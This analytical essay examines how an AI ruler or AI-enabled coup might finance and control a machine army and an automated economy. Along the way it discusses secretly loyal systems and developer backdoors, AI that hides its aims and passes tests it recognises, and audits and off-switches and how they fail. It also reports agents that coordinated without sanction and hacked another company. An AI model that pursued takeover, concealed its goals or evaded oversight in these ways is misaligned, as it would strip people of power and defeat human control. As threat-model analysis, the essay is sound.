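No dictator can run a country alone. He needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders, and millions of people to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, which limits what he can do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. A leader could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems loyal only to him, and then replace even the allies who had helped him into power.

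In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that a small part of an army can defeat the rest because soldiers want to be on the winning side and seldom know what their comrades think. A plotter with a tenth of the army can therefore win by making it look as if everyone has already joined him. Davidson suggested that 10 percent of a robot army might be enough if those robots were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

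Forethought expects pressure to make military AI systems obey the law, so the argument does not assume that they will be loyal to a leader by default. It fears that a head of state might override their obedience to the law in an emergency, that a developer might secretly make the systems he sells loyal to himself, or that someone might hack them.

This does assume that machines can do the whole job, which they can't yet. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that unmanned systems in Ukraine change how many soldiers are needed but do not replace them. Ukraine has created specialist careers for drone operators and a separate branch of its armed forces to employ them. Partial automation leaves some people with a great deal of power. If machines did 95 percent of an army's work, the few technicians who did the rest could stop the army by going on strike.

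Forethought writes mainly about human rulers. It discusses an AI ruler only briefly, in a case where a human seizes power using AI systems that have hidden their own aims and later take power from him. An AI ruler would differ from a human one in three ways. A human ruler has to trust whoever builds his machines, while an AI that was good enough at designing other AI systems could build them itself. A human ruler also dies, and Roman soldiers expected a gift from each new emperor. An AI ruler need not die, so it might never owe such gifts, but it would probably have to update itself and its soldiers, and each update would be like a small succession, since the new version might have different aims. An AI ruler could also fill its army with copies of itself.

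### The yearly cost of a machine

For one machine soldier,

yearly cost = price / service life + upkeep + energy + computing + supervision

Service life is the average time before a machine wears out, becomes obsolete or is lost to the enemy. Supervision covers checking what the machine does and guarding the depots and communications it depends on.

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, roughly estimated most of these costs for a humanoid robot. A robot cost about $100,000 at the time, and if each doubling of production cut the price by 20 percent, a thousandfold increase in output would bring it down to about $10,000. Todd assumed that a robot working around the clock would last three years and that its upkeep would cost a third of its price each year. Electricity would cost about $260 a year. The computing needed to run the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first,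 or $88,000 a year, more than all the other costs together. He expected this cost to become negligible within six years.

Excluding the cost of supervision, these figures add up to about $154,000 a year for the early robot and $6,900 for the later one. Other evidence suggests that the early figure is too low. The Robot Report, a trade publication, cites a leading developer who put the cost of one humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars. According to a 2026 assessment by Epoch AI, a research group, robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, and most demonstrations show them doing specific tasks in specific settings. But Todd was estimating the cost of a robot that could replace a person.

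Suppose such a robot exists and its computing costs almost nothing. Suppose also that a human soldier costs $80,000 a year, including food and housing, and that supervising a machine costs $10,000. Both of these numbers are invented. The machine is cheaper than the soldier if its price is below

break-even price = (80,000 − 10,000 − 260) / (1 / service life + 0.33)

| Average service life | Break-even price |
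|---|---|
| 3 years | about $105,000 |
| 1 year | about $52,000 |
| 3 months | about $16,000 |
| 1 month | about $5,700 |

A $10,000 robot would be worth buying if it lasted more than about eight weeks. The table slightly overstates the relative cost of machines, because war makes human soldiers more expensive too. A government has to recruit and train replacements for the dead and compensate their families.

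The break-even price also depends on how many soldiers a machine can replace. If it takes three machines to do one soldier's work, the break-even price for a machine that lasts three years falls from $105,000 to about $25,000. The drop is more than two thirds because the ruler has to supervise all three machines. For guard duty, the break-even price rises to about $467,000, because a post that needs someone there day and night takes four soldiers working 42 hours a week but only one machine. Even a robot costing several hundred thousand dollars could therefore be worth buying.

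Machines would therefore save the most money in garrisons, where soldiers spend much of their time watching roads, gates and warehouses. An empire needs many garrisons to hold its provinces. Machines would save the least in a war against an enemy who could destroy them within weeks.

### What modern armies spend their money on

Roman soldiers carried fairly simple equipment that could last for years, so men accounted for most of the army's cost. Modern armies spend a much larger share on other things. NATO estimates that in 2025 personnel took 17 percent of defence spending in Luxembourg, 27 percent in the United States, 29 percent in the United Kingdom, 54 percent in Italy and 58 percent in Greece. These shares include civilian staff and pensions as well as soldiers' pay.

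American personnel costs are about $207,000 for each serving member of the armed forces. Replacing all 1.29 million of them with machines at $154,000 each would save about 7 percent of the defence budget. At $6,900 each, the saving would be about 26 percent. Both estimates assume that every personnel cost disappears, although the government would still owe pensions to people who had already served. It might also save something on barracks and rations, which NATO may count outside personnel costs. Most of the 73 percent of the budget not spent on personnel would remain, because it pays for equipment, ammunition, fuel, repairs and buildings.

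Personnel's share of defence spending can fall without soldiers becoming cheaper. In Germany it fell from 51 percent in 2014 to 25 percent in 2025, although the number of soldiers hardly changed and personnel spending rose from about €18 billion to €27 billion. The share fell because total defence spending tripled, with much of the increase going to equipment and operations.

Other NATO members are also spending more on equipment. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, reported that Albania, Luxembourg and Poland would spend half their defence budgets on it in 2026. Such figures show that governments are buying more, but not whether each weapon costs more. Kennedy's example of American aircraft in the 1980s, when spending rose far faster than the number of planes, is better evidence of rising prices, though it is forty years old and covers one kind of weapon. Ukraine, by contrast, has built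 weapons cheap enough that it can afford to lose them.

### Cheap drones and expensive hits

Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2025 they made 4.5 million first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone. Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 of these a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Molloy reports that small drones cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties. Many of them explode on their targets, so they fly only once. Their yearly cost is therefore the price of each drone multiplied by the number used.

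Hitting a well-defended target with drones costs much more than the price of one drone. Euromaidan Press (2025), a Ukrainian news site, quotes the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, on attacks against such targets inside Russia. Ukraine launches 100 to 150 long-range drones at a time, each costing between $20,000 and $80,000, and around 10 arrive. A salvo therefore costs $2 million to $12 million, or $200,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that gets through. The damage is often slight and quickly repaired. Drones do much better against poorly defended targets.

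Hits also become more expensive as the enemy adapts. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which covers the same research, gives Ukrainian military figures for GMLRS, a guided rocket. Nearly 70 percent of the rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025. At a constant price per rocket, each hit at the 8 percent rate would cost almost nine times as much as in 2022.

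Cheap weapons have not removed the need for expensive ones. Ukraine often sends more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the air defences there, then launches cruise missiles or larger drones at the target. Russia uses a similar mixture. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, conclude that drones have supplemented Russia's artillery and missiles without replacing them.

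A machine can also become obsolete before it wears out. In 2023 most small Ukrainian drones used one of two main radio bands, which Russian jammers learned to block. By 2025 operators were using a much wider range of frequencies, and the Russians needed many more jammers to cover it. Both sides also began to guide drones through long optical fibres, which radio jamming can't affect. Molloy found that each side was adapting to the other within weeks. Engineers, spare parts and new production lines are therefore a permanent expense.

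Protecting the people and places that keep drones flying is another cost. Russian units hunt Ukrainian drone operators and jamming equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that Russia still strikes factories, power supplies and transport networks, and that foreign suppliers of parts are unreliable. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, but by 2025 the share had fallen to around 38 percent.

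All these figures come from a war between two states that can both make advanced weapons. An AI that ruled one large territory could face the same costs. If it ruled the whole world, it would have no rival state to shoot down its drones or redesign weapons against them, so the rising costs of staying ahead that Gilpin describes would mostly disappear. It would still have to deal with rebels and saboteurs.

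Saboteurs would probably target the power supply. A million of Todd's robots would draw about 300 megawatts, which one power station could provide. The electricity would cost little, but a few well-placed attacks on power lines could stop the army. A robot garrison would stop working when its batteries ran out, whereas unpaid Spanish soldiers in the Netherlands could live off nearby villages for a year or more. The ruler could give each garrison its own generator or solar panels, at a higher price. The ruler would also need to protect the computers it ran on, since it might not survive their loss.

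### What obedience costs

Roman emperors had to outbid rivals for their soldiers' loyalty, but a bonus is useless to a machine. A machine designed to be obedient might seem likely to stay obedient without pay.

Current AI systems don't support that assumption very well. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports that in 2026 agents run by the AI company OpenAI coordinated in unsanctioned ways and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants investigators of such cases to ask whether the agents' training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. These agents were not soldiers, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how a much more advanced system would treat its subordinates. But it shows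 that a developer can't yet take obedience for granted, even in systems it trained itself.

A ruler that wanted to be sure of its army would have to check it. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers, orders that need more than one person's approval, and an off-switch that works even if the AI doesn't cooperate. It proposes these measures to protect the public from a human plotter, but an AI ruler worried about its own machines would want something similar. Audits take computing power, joint approval slows decisions, and an enemy could gain control of the off-switch.

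Using several suppliers is expensive too, because each design needs its own factories and spare parts. Giving every machine the same software is cheaper, but then one flaw can affect them all. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year (an invented figure) that a flaw or a hacker turns a given design against the ruler. If the whole army uses one design, the ruler has a 63 percent chance of losing control of it within a century. With three independent designs, the chance of losing all three in any given year is one in a million, but the chance of losing at least one is about 3 percent, so over a century the ruler would very probably face a revolt by a third of its army.

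An AI ruler could survive a revolt by a third of its machines if the other two thirds fought back. But machines built to do nothing when orders conflict would let a minority win, as in Davidson's example, where 90 percent stay inactive.

The ruler also has to trust the inspectors. Human inspectors would need pay, and they could refuse to work, as the technicians could. AI inspectors would be cheaper, but if they had the same training as the soldiers, they might share the same hidden flaw. Forethought raises this problem about an AI project that audits its own systems.

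The usual reply is that these costs will fall as developers get better at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. If the yearly chance of failure were 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, even an army with a single design would have about a 1 percent chance of turning on its ruler in a century, and using several designs might not be worth the expense.

The ruler would still have to confirm that the chance was so low. To be 95 percent confident that it was below 0.01 percent, the ruler would need, by a standard statistical rule, about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, each as demanding as a year of real service. An AI ruler might run that many simulations cheaply. But researchers have trained AI systems that hide their aims until they see an opportunity to act, and such a system could pass every simulation it recognised as a test.

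Another reply is that an army of copies would have no reason to rebel, because a rival has nothing to offer soldiers who want what the ruler wants. This holds only if the shared goal is about the world, such as the survival of the empire. If each copy wants to be in charge, the ruler creates a rival with every copy it makes.

Copies with the same goal can also disagree about how to reach it. A copy defending a distant province may see that an order from the capital is based on old information, and judge that the empire would be safer if it ignored the order. Roman frontier armies sometimes chose their own emperors, partly because the reigning emperor was not defending them. The ruler could forbid its copies to act on their own judgement, but would then lose much of the benefit of intelligent soldiers. Copies that learn from experience will also become different from one another, unless the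 ruler keeps resetting them, which erases what they have learned.

Offering soldiers more money was the easiest way to start a revolt, and it would still fail with machines that shared the ruler's goals. A usurper would have to deceive the machines, hack them or exploit a flaw, and far fewer people could do that than could promise soldiers a bonus. The army would then serve whatever goals the ruler had, whether or not they were good for its subjects.

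If this is right, a shortage of resources would affect a machine army differently from a human one. A ruler short of spare parts would have fewer working machines the next year, but the rest would go on obeying. The ruler might still lose a province for lack of force, and with it some of the resources needed to build more machines.

A shortage of money would threaten the machines' obedience if the ruler cut spending on supervision. Audits are tempting to cut because an unchecked army looks the same as one that has passed its checks. Unpaid Spanish soldiers told the government what they were owed, but a hidden flaw might go unnoticed until the machines stopped obeying.

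## Whether a ruler that owns production can run short

Roman emperors and Spanish kings supplied their soldiers with food and arms that other people produced, and much of their trouble came from having to get those goods from the producers. An AI ruler might own the mines, power stations and factories that supply its machine army. It would then have no coin to debase, no need for bankers and few taxpayers to lose, but its energy, materials, machines and time would still be limited.

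### Taxing and owning

A ruler that taxes takes a share of what other people make. It has to find out what they have, get them to hand some over, and leave them enough to live on and keep producing. A ruler that owns production starts with the whole output and gives up only what its machines and any people it supports consume.

The owner also bears losses that a tax collector can leave to others. A Roman farmer whose crop failed still owed a fixed amount of wheat in tax. An owner that builds the wrong factory bears the whole loss, and it has no market prices from which to learn that copper is getting scarce. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner could collect it. An AI with sensors in every factory could collect far more of it than a ministry could.

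The Soviet Union is the closest precedent, since the state owned nearly all the land and factories and still ran short of grain. The shortages arose partly because farm workers had little reason to work hard, a problem machines would not have. Bad investment decisions also contributed, and an AI ruler could make those too.

A state can also get most of its revenue from a few companies without owning them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect governments to replace income taxes with taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A ruler who depends on a few companies has few taxpayers to watch, but each one can bargain. If five companies supplied 75 percent of the state's revenue in equal shares, losing one would cost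 it 15 percent of the total.

### A budget without money

An owner can write its budget in goods and energy:

output = control and defence + upkeep + new investment

Control and defence covers the machine army, the audits that keep it obedient and the policing of people. Upkeep covers replacing whatever wears out, and food and housing for any people the ruler supports. New investment uses what remains to add capacity.

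Suppose output is 100, of which 20 goes to control and defence, 40 to upkeep and 40 to new investment. A war that adds 30 to defence cuts new investment to 10. The economy grows more slowly, but upkeep is still fully covered and the ruler needs nobody's consent. If the war adds 60 instead, defence takes 80 and leaves only 20 for upkeep. If a fifth of the machines wear out each year, the ruler can replace only half of those, and next year's output is 90. Defence still takes 80, which leaves 10 for upkeep when 36 is needed. The year after that, output is about 77, which is less than defence alone requires.

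A ruler that owns production can free up resources now by putting off maintenance, but its machines will produce less later. This is like borrowing, with the lost production as interest, except that the ruler cannot default. Philip II could suspend payments to his bankers and go on collecting taxes the next day, but a worn-out power station generates less electricity until it is repaired or replaced.

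Over longer periods, the ruler's position depends on which part of the budget grows faster. If control costs grow at a rate h and output at a rate g, then

yearly growth in control's share of output ≈ h − g

If control costs start at 20 percent of output and grow by 5 percent a year while output grows by 3 percent, their share of output doubles in about 36 years. After about 57 years they take up all the output left after upkeep. In practice this would happen sooner, because growth slows as investment shrinks. If control costs instead grow by 1 percent a year, their share halves in about 35 years, which leaves the ruler more output for everything else.

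### The case for escape

An owner of automated production might keep h below g because it no longer has to satisfy people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even oppressive governments eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. An emperor who taxed away a farmer's seed lost the next year's tax, but a ruler with automated farms would not need that tax.

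The usual precedent is a state that lives on oil. Drago and Laine predict an "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies stop investing in people because AI earns them more. The name adapts "resource curse", the economists' term for countries doing badly despite rich natural resources. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the text that AI systems process, makes the same comparison and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty.

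That description is wrong about Oman. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog thought that rulers share the money when they believe it will help them stay in power. Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that some scholars use the political curse to mean that oil makes countries less democratic, while others mean that it helps existing autocracies last.

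The main effect on the ruler's budget is that spending on people becomes optional. The Sultan of Oman, for example, could have cut his clinics in a bad year without losing much oil. Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, are concerned with what would happen to the people of such a state, who might lose their food and land to the ruler's machines. They do not set out to show that the state would be solvent.

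*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people can do, could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. The institution could preserve those goals exactly by storing many digital copies and correcting any errors. But the paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and have given it the means to defend itself, which removes the rivals who made empires expensive.

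### A doubling every year

Fast growth would let a ruler afford control costs that ruined slower-growing empires. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others, and companion tables of the machines and buildings each industry uses. Making more steel takes more ore, electricity and machinery, which in turn take other things to make. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. The US economy grows far more slowly than that today because the supply of workers is limited. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because extra factories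 would have nobody to staff them.

Binder treated workers as one more product, made of robots and computer chips. The modelled economy then doubled in about a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of total output. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), estimating that robot factories using existing physical technology could copy themselves about once a year.

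A ruler would not reinvest everything. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, growing about 50 percent a year. An AI ruler could therefore spend the other half on armies, police and palaces and still grow faster than any country ever has.

Von Neumann's rate is a ceiling, since it assumes the economy makes every product in exactly the right proportions. Binder thinks real growth could still be faster, because a robot economy would abandon methods designed for human workers. He also admits he left out the rising cost of materials as the best deposits run out. One good forecast supports the method. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting a familiar economy five years ahead, and nobody has observed an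 automated one.

### What running AI costs now

These growth rates depend on AI labour being cheap. In 2023 Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argued that the number of AI workers would grow very fast if each needed about as much computation as a human brain and computation cost no more than it did then. It added that the amount of computation an AI would need to replace a worker adequately was very uncertain.

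Robots are already fairly cheap to buy. According to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing $30-an-hour labour. A robot working at a fifth of the speed would take about 30 weeks. Both estimates leave out the cost of computing and assume that the robot can do the job, which today's robots mostly can't.

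Computers account for most of the current cost of running AI. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Project Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. It called for about 10 gigawatts of data centres, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Suppose $35 billion of that buys servers and $15 billion buys buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. Companies disagree about how long servers last. Meta assumed five and a half years in 2025, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly.

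| Yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre | Servers last 5 years | Servers last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing servers | $7.0 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Replacing buildings and power equipment | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Total | about $8.4 billion | about $13 billion |

Electricity is 5 to 7 percent of the total, so an AI ruler with costs like these would spend far more on new chips than on power. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

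Drago and Laine write that a state can't run out of AI as it can run out of oil. This is true of the software, which the ruler can copy for almost nothing, but chips wear out. If a ruler's servers were evenly spread in age and lasted five years, and its chip factories stopped, it would lose half its computing power in two and a half years. The loss might be slower, because companies often replace working servers when faster ones appear, and a ruler without competitors could keep using old chips until they broke.

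### Rivals, size and physical limits

Competitors could also grow at these rates. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times its rival's output. But the leader keeps that lead only if it reinvests as large a share of its output as its rival does. Suppose the ruler spends half its output on control and its economy doubles every 20 months, while a rival reinvests nearly everything and doubles every 12. The rival would catch up in five years. Kennedy described heavy military spending wearing down a leading power over decades, and in an automated economy this could happen within a single decade.

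The ruler's defence costs would rise too. If its army has to match the rival's, and the rival's army grows at the same rate as the rival's economy, then h is that rate. Defence that starts at 20 percent of the ruler's output would take all of it in just under six years. If both economies grew at the same rate, defence would stay at 20 percent.

A single ruler of the whole world would avoid this race, but might govern badly. The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a world government would probably over-reach by promising more than it could deliver. Outside threats often unite nations, and a world government would face none, so he expects it to get less loyalty and more local complaints, and to underestimate how serious those complaints are. He is writing about governments that rule through people. A ruler with obedient machines would depend less on its subjects'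 loyalty, but over-reach would still waste its output.

Large organisations also spend a larger share of their effort on coordination than small ones do. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI would change this. According to a summary of the post by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, the effort needed to coordinate human employees grows faster than their number, which limits how large a company can grow. Copies of one AI serving the same person could cooperate with far less effort, so they could run much larger parts of an economy.

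Hanson had doubted a similar argument in 2011, when Shulman suggested that copied human minds might form "superorganisms" whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he replied that the copies would still need property rights to protect them from other people's copies. Once those rights existed, applying them within a group would take little effort compared with making all its members share the same values. He thought Shulman had shown at most that organisations of copies might be somewhat larger. His reply applies less to a single ruler, because it assumes there are other people's copies to guard against.

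The dispute comes down to how control costs change with size. If they rise in proportion to output raised to a power k, then

h ≈ k × g

If the resources needed for control grow in proportion to output raised to the power k, and control starts at 20 percent of output, the result depends on whether k is above or below 1. With k at 1.1, a 64-fold increase in output raises control's share to about 30 percent. With k at 0.9, the share falls to about 13 percent. With k at 1.5, control would take all output by the time output had grown 25-fold. Faster growth doesn't help when k is above 1, because it only makes control's share rise sooner. This is a form of Tainter's falling return on complexity.

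Nobody knows what k would be for an AI ruler. If checking a random sample of machines were enough, the sample could stay about the same size however many machines there were, and k would be close to 0. If the ruler had to check every pair of machines for secret cooperation, the number of checks would rise with the square of the number of machines, and k would approach 2. Cooperation is worth worrying about because OpenAI agents coordinated in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and a ruler that inspected machines one at a time could miss such coordination.

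Growth also has to slow at some point. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and thinks climate damage would limit the use of coal and gas before supplies ran short. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace fossil fuels, but the economy would then take closer to two years than one to double. Minerals would last longer, and since mining is only about 1 percent of output, even large increases in its cost would matter little.

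Energy sets a harder limit. People now use about 20 terawatts. If the ruler's output doubled every year and energy use rose in step, energy use would reach 1,280 terawatts in six years, about 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If the extra energy came from nuclear plants, their waste heat would warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. More efficient machines would postpone the limit, and a ruler that didn't care about people or farmland could tolerate more heat. Unless it expanded into space, its growth would still end within decades.

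Once output stops growing, any steady rise in control costs eventually strains the ruler's resources. If those costs start at 1 percent of output and grow by 1 percent a year, they reach half of output after about 390 years. That is a long time by Roman standards, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are discussing millions of years. Rule for that long requires control costs to stop growing, which is plausible only if no enemy, inside or outside, keeps finding new ways to attack.

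### While the ruler still needs people

An AI that took power before robots could run the economy would depend on human workers, and so would its army. In Binder's model of AGI arriving today, total output takes several years to double because the world has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year over a similar period. If the automated part of the economy started at 1 percent of today's output and doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to equal today's economy. If it doubled every two years, it would take about 13.

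During those years the ruler would be short of nearly everything it wanted to buy. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and builders' time, and thinks more people might work in factories than before. The ruler would also depend on foreign suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. A ruler that didn't control the Netherlands would have to pay ASML's price or build a substitute, which could take years.

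The ruler would have to pay these people in money, goods or promises, and its promises would be worth little. Philip II settled with his Genoese bankers because he expected to need them again. An AI ruler would expect to need nobody once the robots were ready, so a worker who accepted a pension from it, or a supplier who gave it ten years' credit, would have no way to make it pay. People who foresaw this would demand payment in advance. The ruler would therefore find borrowing hardest in its most expensive years, which is when rulers usually borrow.

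Human workers would also have the most power over the ruler at the beginning. Binder argues that leaving one task in 20 to people would not stop growth, because workers freed from the other 19 could do it until production had grown 20-fold. But his argument covers only how many workers the economy needs, and production would stop if they refused to do the task. The ruler could avoid this by automating that task first or paying well for it. *Position* urges governments to tax AI early, before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. An AI ruler's subjects would have a similar reason to bargain while it still needed their work.

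### Arrears, debasement, default and lost provinces

| Trouble in Rome or Spain | Under an AI ruler that owns automated production | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wage arrears | Change form, into overdue repairs and skipped audits | Stay as they were while the ruler needs human soldiers, technicians or suppliers |
| Debasement | Changes form, into shoddy goods that the ruler counts at full value | Returns as inflation if the ruler pays people in money it issues |
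| Default | Vanishes, since the ruler has no lenders | Returns if it buys on credit during the transition or from other states; worn-out machines take its place |
| Lost provinces | Stay | Vanish only if one ruler holds the whole world and its machines remain obedient |

Shoddy goods were common in the Soviet Union, where managers met targets set by weight or number and let quality fall. An AI ruler that gave each factory a quota could get the same result if the systems running the factories put meeting the quota ahead of its purpose. It would then have fewer working tanks than its records showed, much as late Roman coins contained less silver than their face value implied.

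Losing a province could hurt a ruler that owns production more than it hurt Rome. When the western empire lost most of its taxes from Numidia, other provinces kept paying. An automated economy depends on specialised factories, and a ruler that lost the one region making its chips would soon be unable to replace its computers anywhere. Each defeat in the loop of lost revenue would then reduce output by far more than the province itself had produced.

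An AI ruler could guard against shortages by building every essential factory in several provinces, but this would use output that could have gone into growth. It would also give each province the means to survive alone. Postumus could hold Gaul for years because he had its taxes and legions, and a machine governor with its own chip factories, power stations and army would be in the same position.
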